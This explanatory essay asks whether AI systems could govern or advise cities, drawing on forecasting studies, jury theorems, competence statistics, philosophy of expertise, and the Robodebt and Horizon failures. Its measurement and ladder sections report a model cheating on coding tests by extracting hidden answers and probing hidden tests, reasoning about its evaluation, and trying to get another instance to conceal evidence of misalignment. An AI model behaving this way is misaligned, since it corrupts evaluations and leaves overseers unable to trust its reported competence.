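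Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone if people received feedback (g = 0.30), but did worse if they didn't (g = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see outcomes to learn when the explanations are reliable.

The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 measurements, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so another difference between the experiments could explain the result.

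Theoretical work supports the general idea. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves that Condorcet's guarantee can still hold when voters learn their own reliability from feedback and abstain if they aren't confident enough. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) similarly finds that letting voters hold back some of their votes works well if they can judge the quality of their own information.

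All of this depends on people finding out whether they were right. A flood council would learn within days whether the AI's river forecasts were accurate, and could get better at deciding when to overrule them, but it would get no such feedback on where to put a barrier.

### When a formula combines separate answers

The best evidence that people can improve on an AI comes from diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform for 2,133 written medical cases with known answers. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician or model listed possible diagnoses from most to least likely.

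The formula gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for the physician or model that wrote the list. Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one. Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. They counted how often the correct diagnosis came first, in the top three or in the top five.

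The five models together were more accurate than 85 percent of the physicians. Yet adding one physician raised the accuracy of every model, and adding more raised it further. The mixed groups were also more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

This worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55 to 65 percent. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to correct the first.

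The result is consistent with the theorem that the better of two voters should settle every disagreement, because a ranked list contains more information than a vote. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician has a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while the physician lists only a blood clot. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and the blood clot scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the clot wins. The physician has in effect decided between the model's top two diagnoses, even though the model has more weight.

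Diagnosis also has thousands of possible answers, so mistaken diagnoses are spread across many answers while correct ones coincide. In a yes-or-no referendum, such as one on whether to build a barrier, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so we should expect a smaller gain from mixing people and AI than in diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues also call their gains an upper bound for clinical practice, since the platform's editors may have left out many common, easy cases.

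Blending has also worked in forecasting. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, but a blend of the two beat the markets alone. The order in which people and the AI answer also seems to matter when the AI receives the advice. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, seeing the median human forecast improved the accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude 2 by 17 to 28 percent, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

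A formula for combining people's answers with an AI's can succeed where a person fails because it uses the same weights in every case and bases them on past accuracy, so overconfidence about a particular case can't change them. It also uses answers that people gave before seeing the AI's, so the AI can't have influenced those answers.

### Replacing the human crowd with several AIs

A city might instead combine several AI systems and leave people out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion between models improves accuracy when the models are different, but not when they are copies of the same one. Averaging repeated answers from one system also helps, because it reduces random variation. In tests of *AIA Forecaster*, error as measured by the Brier score fell sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, and only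 modestly from five to 15.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examine how such a panel would look to the people it advises. Their paper is theoretical. It assumes that K advisers err independently and that each is right with the same probability p. The panel shows "visible dissent" if at least two advisers are on each side. The probability of this is

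1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p), where q = 1 − p.

As a panel of advisers grows, a correct majority becomes almost certain under Condorcet's theorem, but so does visible dissent. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet people see a split in about 61 percent of cases.

As a panel grows, a visible split approaches certainty faster than a correct majority if p is below 4/5, and more slowly if p is above it. For large panels, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly in proportion to (2√(pq))^K, and the chance of no visible split shrinks roughly in proportion to p^K. These rates are equal when 4q = p, or p = 4/5. Below that level, a large enough panel is more likely to be divided than to have a correct majority. Visible dissent first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with six advisers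 at p = 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75.

A city that rejected its panel's advice whenever the panel split would therefore throw away a lot of good advice. But a narrow split is still a reason to trust the advice less. With 14 advisers at p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall and 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Correlated errors would also make unanimity weaker evidence than the formula implies. Sasahara and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of how people react to a divided panel.

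### When human input still improves accuracy

For forecasts, we can calculate when people should have any weight in a blend. Let A be the AI's Brier score and H the people's. An error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and C is the average product of the AI's error and the people's error on the same question. If people have weight w and the AI has weight 1 − w, the blend's Brier score is

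(1 − w)² × A + 2w(1 − w) × C + w² × H

Giving people a small weight improves on the AI alone exactly when C is less than A. If r = C/√(AH) measures the overlap between their errors and the AI's, this condition becomes r < √(A/H). As the AI improves and A falls, people's errors must overlap less with the AI's for people to contribute anything.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which people's Brier score is 0.12 and the overlap stays at 0.6.

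| AI's Brier score | Best weight for people | Blend with the best weights | Blend with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 50% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 0.10 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0.06 | 12% | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0.040 | 0.061 |

When the AI and the people are equally good, blending their forecasts cuts the Brier score (lower is better) by a fifth. When the AI's score is half the people's, the best blend improves on the AI's score by only about 2 percent, and equal weights make it clearly worse. By the same formula, an AI whose Brier score is twice the market's can still improve the market forecast if it is given some weight, as long as the overlap between their errors is below about 0.71.

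A recent business experiment shows what can happen when the AI is much better than people at the task. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models and people compare pairs of technology projects, drawn from 30 that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predict which would raise more. The researchers turned these choices into rankings and scored each by its correlation with the amounts eventually raised, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

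The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Three trained investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. A blend of the best model and the best investor scored 0.67, so adding the investor made the model's ranking worse. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap".

They used simple averaging and voting, though, which didn't adjust weights for past accuracy as Zöller's formula did. With well-estimated weights, the investor might have had little influence and done little harm. The best model is also easier to identify after the results are in. The models' accuracy rankings in a second sample of projects were only moderately correlated with those in the first (0.54), so someone choosing a single model beforehand might not have picked the best one.

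The ranking score also did not show how well the managers picked the best projects. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's choices raised only 50 percent as much. Most of the managers' ranking mistakes were among mediocre projects, where they mattered little. A city that compared its AI with its voters only on average accuracy could similarly overlook that one of them was better at the few most important decisions.

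Across these studies, adding people improved on the AI alone when they answered separately, made different mistakes from the AI and weren't much worse than it, or when they were better than the AI. The gain seems to shrink as models improve. In Zöller and colleagues' study, adding physicians improved the weakest model's results most and the best model's least. All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the gain from adding physicians to current models could be smaller.

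People's errors may also become more like the AI's. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including Pros, now use language models. This can make each forecaster more accurate but make combining their forecasts with an AI's less useful, because their answers may already include the AI's mistakes. A city that wanted its residents' votes to improve an AI's decisions would need to collect at least some of those votes before publishing the AI's recommendation.

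### How far these tests are from governing

None of these experiments gave people a failed or corrupted AI to overrule. They measure what human input adds to a working system, so even if people only made the AI's results worse, that wouldn't show that a veto is useless as a safeguard.

The questions are also narrower than those a government faces. The forecasters did not choose them, and the answers usually arrived within months. Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to politics. It publishes forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, which will allow a direct comparison as more of the events are decided.

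The AI forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But policy decisions usually require conditional forecasts, such as how much flood damage a city will suffer if it builds a barrier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test.

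Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be enough to choose a policy, because the council needs to know what the policy itself would change. Cities tend to build flood barriers when they expect worse storms, so learning that a city will build one could be a reason to predict more flooding, even if the barrier itself would reduce it.

Longer-term questions may also stay unscored. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI estimated a 7 percent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. According to its explanation, the country doesn't routinely track colds across the population, so a decline of that size might be impossible to verify.

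## Testing competence on questions that cannot be scored

A group that adopts expert rule needs to know who its most competent member is. A city can compare an AI's river forecasts with what the river does, but it has no such check on most government decisions. Without one, it can't tell whether the AI's competence is 95 percent or 99.9 percent, or whether the AI is less competent than the council.

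### Why governing leaves a poor record

A city decides whether to build a flood barrier perhaps once in a generation, and that decision will probably never be scored. If a hundred similar towns drew lots for barriers, researchers could compare the damage in towns with and without them, but that would score the policy on average, not any one town's decision.

Even the outcomes people see can mislead them. If an AI wrongly rejects a flood barrier, a flood soon reveals the mistake, but if it orders a barrier that nobody needed, the dry streets behind it look like success. An AI that built barriers everywhere could waste a fortune and still appear to have a perfect record. Where residents disagree about the values at stake, outcomes cannot settle which decision was right.

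A test also covers only the kinds of question its designers included. Suppose one governing decision in twenty is of a kind they omitted. An AI that is right on 99.9 percent of the other decisions could be right on as few as 94.9 percent overall. Wars, epidemics and other rare emergencies are the kinds most likely to be left out, and errors in them do the most harm.

### How many scored decisions a claim of competence needs

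Suppose an AI makes n independent decisions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. With 95 percent confidence, we can rule out any error rate that would make the run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate we can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The table shows how many decisions an error-free record must contain, and how long a government would need to build one if it made one scored major decision a week.

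| Accuracy to establish | Decisions without an error | Years at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 299 | 5.8 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 58 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 576 |

One major decision a week is a generous estimate if we count only those whose correct answer eventually becomes known, though people can disagree about what counts as major. At four a year, establishing 99.9 percent accuracy would take about 750 years. A single mistake would raise the number of decisions needed from about 3,000 to about 4,740. An AI that made one such decision a week for a four-year term without any mistake would have shown only that its accuracy was above about 98.6 percent.

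The decisions must also be independent. If the AI tends to get a whole storm right or wrong, 3,000 river forecasts from 30 storms may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. The count of trials arguably starts again whenever the developer retrains the system, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

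Showing that an AI is better than people on average takes much less evidence. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the electorate is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, about 420 scored decisions give a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That might be enough for someone who cares only about average accuracy. But that many decisions can't rule out a catastrophic failure once in a thousand decisions, and the case for a human veto is based largely on such rare failures.

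### A novice choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The layperson can't use her own opinions on the subject, because she either has none or doesn't trust them. A council that hears one AI recommend a barrier and another advise against it is in the same position. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use.

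A layperson can listen to two experts argue. Many of their premises will be too specialized for her to tell whether they are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this inference can be reasonable, but warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right, so this sign is almost useless for judging an AI.

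She can also count how many other experts agree with each side, or look at credentials, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement by those who award them. His warning here concerns a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru accepts a claim. A follower's agreement is further evidence for it only if

P(follower agrees, given that the claim is true) > P(follower agrees, given that the claim is false)

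A blind follower agrees with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence. An AI trained to imitate another AI's answers would be a follower of this kind. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general. For example, if a follower chose the guru after careful checks, his agreement may be some evidence that the guru is right. A council can't weigh the agreement of five AI systems until it knows how they came to agree.

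Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. AI developers have a similar interest in the results of tests on their own systems, and outside testers may depend on the developers for access to those systems. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but cautions against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

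Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether it happens. Anyone can then check a claim that was esoteric when the expert made it. If an expert is repeatedly right about such claims, the novice can infer that the expert has some special knowledge without understanding any of it. The best AI systems now have records of this kind in forecasting.

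Goldman adds that proven experts can vouch for people they train or assess, which extends trust to experts without records of their own. By the same reasoning, a proven AI might vouch for its successor. But a record is proof of competence only in the subject where it was made.

### Fields in which outsiders have no test

Some fields have no test that outsiders can check the way they can check a predicted eclipse. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test of expertise in it whose results they can interpret, and no other field with such a test depends on it. Particle physics meets the first condition but not the second, since nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Morality plausibly meets both. A person with poor moral judgment can't recognize good moral advice,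 and bad advice doesn't cause a failure that anyone can see, such as a bridge collapse.

The barrier decision involves both questions whose answers residents can test and questions whose answers they can't. Anyone can check a forecast of the river's height. Most residents can't follow the theory of turbulent flow, but they can trust it because forecasts that use it succeed. They probably have no similar way to test a judgment about what the city owes to each district.

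Nguyen argues that expert advice on an island can still be useful, because most people are partial experts in morality and can recognize someone better than themselves. An adviser might repeatedly raise arguments that people hadn't considered but accept on reflection. Residents could come to respect an AI in this way, but an AI that was merely very persuasive would give them the same experience.

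That may be a good enough reason for one person to follow an AI's advice, but expert rule needs more, because a ruler also governs people who would have chosen a different expert. Following the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Nguyen distinguishes a private reason to trust an expert from a public license, a way of evaluating experts that all sides accept. People on an island choose experts by their own judgment of the subject, so those who disagree about the subject will choose different experts. Residents who think the city should protect the most property would choose a different AI from residents who think it should protect the poorest district. Nguyen argues that no public license is possible on an island where people substantially disagree.

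Nguyen also worries that mistakes reinforce themselves. Someone with a badly flawed moral sense will choose advisers who share the flaw, become more confident when those advisers agree, and then choose the next advisers with even less doubt. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. A city with an unjust tradition could test several AIs, prefer the one that best expressed the tradition, and take its choice as confirmation of the tradition.

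### Measurement problems even where answers exist

Computer programming should be one of the easiest fields to test an AI in, because a program can be run to see whether it works. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests were. The time horizon METR estimated therefore depended on how it scored such cases.

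| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust, and relied partly on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. How to treat cheating also depends on what a city wants to know. Cheating can reveal skill at finding loopholes, which is a kind of capability, but residents are unlikely to count it in a ruler's favor.

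METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in office. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

Answer keys can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the coding test SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It believed that material from the older test had leaked into models' training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the new test's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that were not in the instructions. Others checked so little that incomplete programs passed.

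The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80 percent must have passed many broken ones, so its score did not measure programming skill alone. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had also already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

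These faults matter more when a test has to show higher accuracy. If 1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, an AI that is always right will score 99 percent, while an AI that has learned the key's mistakes could score 100. Nobody can establish 99.9 percent accuracy without a key that is more accurate than that, and for questions about justice, the key would be somebody's moral opinion.

### Carrying competence over from scored questions

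One response is to infer competence on unscored questions from competence on scored ones. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog draws an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction rather than philosophy but still produced a general ability to reason. People used that ability to reach philosophical conclusions that gave them no reproductive advantage. An AI trained to reason well about other things might acquire philosophical ability in the same way. The blogger gives perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger also concedes that better reasoning might only make an AI's views more consistent, which would not correct the wrong starting values.

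The essay describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman as arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. The developers would then test which did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would ask the winner the questions that cannot be scored and trust its answers.

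The proposal works to the extent that accuracy on scored questions correlates with accuracy on unscored ones across ways of reasoning. Call this correlation r. The best of ten candidates on the scored questions will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. If the relationship is linear, we should expect that candidate to be about 1.5 × r standard deviations above average on the unscored questions. That is a useful gain of about 0.8 standard deviations if r is 0.5, but no gain over picking a candidate at random if r is zero.

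Nobody can measure r directly, because that would require scoring the questions that cannot be scored. Developers could treat one scored field as unscored, select the AI on its scores in the others, and then check how well it does in the field they left out. This test would be worth running, but it would show only how competence carries over between fields that have answers. Even there, carryover can't be assumed, since the models' rankings in Csaszar and colleagues' crowdfunding experiment were only moderately stable between two samples of the same task.

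Moral questions raise a more basic difficulty, which the essay acknowledges. The right answer may depend on having the right starting intuitions, and the scored questions may not select for them. An AI that gives the poorest district half its proper weight can forecast the river as well as one that gives it full weight, so no amount of forecasting would distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent AIs might lack some human biases, such as our insensitivity to large numbers. That would remove some errors, but two unbiased reasoners could still start from different values.

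### A ladder in which each evaluator grades the next

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes what the essay calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers like their conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The ladder relies on people often being able to recognize good work that they couldn't have produced. For example, many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write as he did.

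There is some mathematical support for this. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022) study judges who assign weights to experts. A judge estimates each expert's competence by how often the expert agrees with her. If her competence is 1/2 + a, the expert's is 1/2 + b and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

1/2 + 2ab

As long as a is positive, better experts agree with her more often, so she ranks them all correctly even if they are all better than she is.

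In one of their examples, five experts have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The last outweighs the other four combined, so expert rule, in which the best expert decides alone, is optimal and is right 90 percent of the time. A judge with a competence of 0.6 chooses weights that make the group right 89.8 percent of the time, against 82 percent under simple majority rule. But she would need a competence above 0.962 to choose weights that produce expert rule. A weak judge can therefore get nearly all the accuracy a group of advisers can provide without being able to tell that one of them should rule.

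The model assumes the judge knows exactly how often she agrees with each expert, but real judges have to estimate this. A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 agrees with the 0.7 expert 54 percent of the time and with the 0.9 expert 58 percent of the time. She would need about 1,700 questions to have a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference between them, which is the standard I use, while a judge with an accuracy of 0.95 would need about 75.

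If a is negative, meaning that a judge is wrong more often than right on some question, the judge rates the worst experts highest. If the first human graders were misled about a moral issue in this way, each generation of AIs would become better at defending the mistake, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chamber. Adding graders may not help, because more than one judge was rarely useful in simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues.

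Small risks also accumulate as the ladder gets longer. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of approving a sound successor, and the process never recovers from a faulty one, all ten steps succeed only about 60 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of success over ten steps, each step would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable. Bentham's Bulldog mentions two other ways the ladder could fail. Recognizing good philosophy may eventually stop being easier than doing it, and an ideal utilitarian and an ideal follower of Kant may reason equally well and never agree.

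OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro offers some evidence on whether AI evaluators would do this job well. After an automated filter flagged tasks, AI agents examined them and a researcher reviewed the agents' findings. Experienced engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks. The agent-assisted review found 27.4 percent of the benchmark broken, while the engineers found 34.1 percent broken. The largest gap concerned tests that let incomplete programs pass, which were the main fault in 4.1 percent of tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. The AI graders were useful but seemed more lenient than people, even on questions where they could run the code.

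The other result is more worrying for a ladder. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. If an evaluator cooperates with the system it grades, every later step of the ladder becomes unreliable.

### Agreement between differently built systems

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they converge, since systems that were all finding the truth should reach the same answers. If two AIs are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they are right in 98.8 percent of the cases where they agree. If the second is wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, the figure falls to 93.5 percent, not much better than either alone.

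The city could measure the 60 percent overlap only on scored questions. The models are likely to share moral errors that were common in their training data, so the overlap on moral questions may well be large, as it was between the language models in Zöller and colleagues' medical study.

Disagreement is more informative because it needs no answer key. When two systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 percent of questions, their average error rate must be at least 10 percent. A developer who claimed that both systems were 99.9 percent accurate on moral questions would have to explain any disagreement rate above 0.2 percent. This method can refute a claim of competence on unscored questions, but it can't establish one, because two systems with the same bias can give the same wrong answers.

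### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to find the weakest step in the other's argument, and the judge may be able to assess that step without solving the whole problem. In Goldman's terms, a good debate breaks an esoteric conclusion into claims that a novice can check.

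One AI might tell the council that the river will overflow within ten years, and its opponent might trace the claim to a faulty gauge, which the council can send someone to check. If the AIs argue about what the city owes to future residents, there may be no such fact to check, only competing considerations that the council must weigh for itself.

In a simple model, a share k of debates come down to a step that the judge can check correctly. In the rest, she follows whichever side argues better, which is the right side half the time. Her accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which is 90 percent when k is 0.8 and 55 percent when k is 0.1. If the wrong answer is easier to argue for, perhaps because it flatters the audience, she can do worse than chance. Debate therefore seems most promising for questions that are hard but could in principle be scored.

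### Scoring deciders against one another

Peer-based methods score each decider by comparing its answers with those of the others. The formula for agreement makes this possible with three or more deciders. If p₁ and p₂ are the competences of two independent deciders and A₁₂ is how often they agree, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

With three deciders there are three such equations and three unknown competences. Suppose the city's AI agrees with the crowd on 86 percent of questions and with the expert panel on 81.5 percent, while the crowd and the panel agree on 78 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.81 for the AI, so the city can calculate that the AI's competence is 0.95 without knowing the answer to any of the questions.

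All three would agree at the same rates if they were usually wrong and the AI's competence were 5 percent, so the city has to assume that they do better than chance. It must also assume that their errors are independent. In the earlier example of shared training data, all three are as accurate as before but their errors overlap. The crowd and the panel then agree with the AI in 91 and 86 percent of cases and with each other in about 80.4 percent, so the same calculation puts the AI's competence at about 99.3 percent instead of the true 95. This makes the AI's error rate look like a seventh of what it is, because the crowd and the panel share many of its mistakes.

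Using these scores to train or reward the deciders adds another problem. Some peer-prediction schemes pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, to encourage honest answers when the truth is unavailable. An AI rewarded this way might learn to predict what others will say, even on questions where it could have corrected them.

Bentham's Bulldog recommends using a variety of methods and trusting the answers they agree on. By Goldman's condition, agreement is evidence only if the methods are less likely to agree on a mistake than on the truth. Debate judges, graders on a ladder and the deciders in a peer comparison may all have learned their values from the same society. If that society undervalues its poorest district, they could all reach the same wrong answer about every barrier.

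## Records of failure when one system or one ruler decides

Suppose a government decides a million benefit claims a year, with a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong. If officials decide the claims separately and their errors are independent, they will make about 10,000 errors, give or take 100. If a single system decides every claim, and any error it makes affects all of them, it has a 99 percent chance of getting every claim right and a 1 percent chance of getting every claim wrong. The average is 10,000 errors in both cases, but only the single system has a realistic chance of getting all million wrong.

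Most arrangements fall between these extremes. With n cases, an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of the total is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the total typically strays from the average.

| Correlation between any two errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
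| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99,500 |

Officials who learn from the same manual already make somewhat correlated errors, so the first row is an idealized case. In the third row, the correlation is too weak to notice by comparing a few decisions, but the standard deviation is about as large as the average.

Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If each error does the same damage regardless of the number of errors, the arrangements are equally bad on average. But harm can grow faster than the number of errors, because a million appeals would overwhelm courts that can hear 10,000. If harm grew with the square of the number of errors, the single system's expected harm would be about 100 times the officials'.

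A real system is more likely to be wrong about one kind of person than about everyone. Suppose it always misjudges the 1 percent of claimants whose pay varies from week to week, and no one else. It makes 10,000 errors a year, the same as the officials. Over ten yearly claims, the officials would misjudge about one claimant in ten at least once, but fewer than one in 200 more than once. The system would misjudge the same 10,000 people every year, and asking it to look again would change nothing. However, once someone finds a shared fault, a single correction fixes every future case.

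### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used income averaging to spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year, then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing for the other half, when she studies and claims a benefit. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported none. Under a hypothetical rule that cut the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$2,275. Averaging works for people with steady earnings. According to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report on the scheme, it is unlikely to be accurate for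 people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business gives higher figures, A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, apparently because it counts all the money the government demanded and not only what it collected.

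In November 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that could have stopped it. The advice was that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. A different department was developing the scheme, and the later inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to it at the time. By the end of 2016, the public was criticizing the scheme heavily, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

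People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging and several oversight agencies investigated. Each tribunal decision corrected one debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. The government changed the rule only after Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts, brought a case in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, and the court made an order, with the government's consent, that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

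That was five years after the legal advice, and repaying people took even longer. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026.

The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations, several of which address how to correct a faulty rule as well as the individual cases it affects. It recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal problems and report them to senior officials. It also recommended that governments let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and consider setting up a body to audit such systems.

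### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied, in about September 1999. Bugs sometimes made it show losses that had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system reached the branches. But the Post Office maintained for years that the data was always accurate, and held the postmasters who ran branches under contract liable for the losses it showed.

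The Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 defendants, and possibly more, were not convicted. Families have attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish the cause of these deaths, but it considers the connection a real possibility.

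People made the formal decisions in the cases involving Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Managers chose whether to suspend a postmaster, prosecutors whether to bring charges, and courts whether to convict. But they all relied on Horizon's accounts, so a fault in the accounts could mislead all of them. The bugs were intermittent, but the data was assumed to be reliable in every case, which allowed the errors to lead to convictions.

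Horizon's victims also produced evidence that seemed to support it. The inquiry has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant immediate imprisonment. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall first. Anyone who trusted the system would have seen each plea and repayment as another case in which Horizon had been right. An AI ruler's record could become misleading in the same way if disputing its decisions left people worse off than accepting them.

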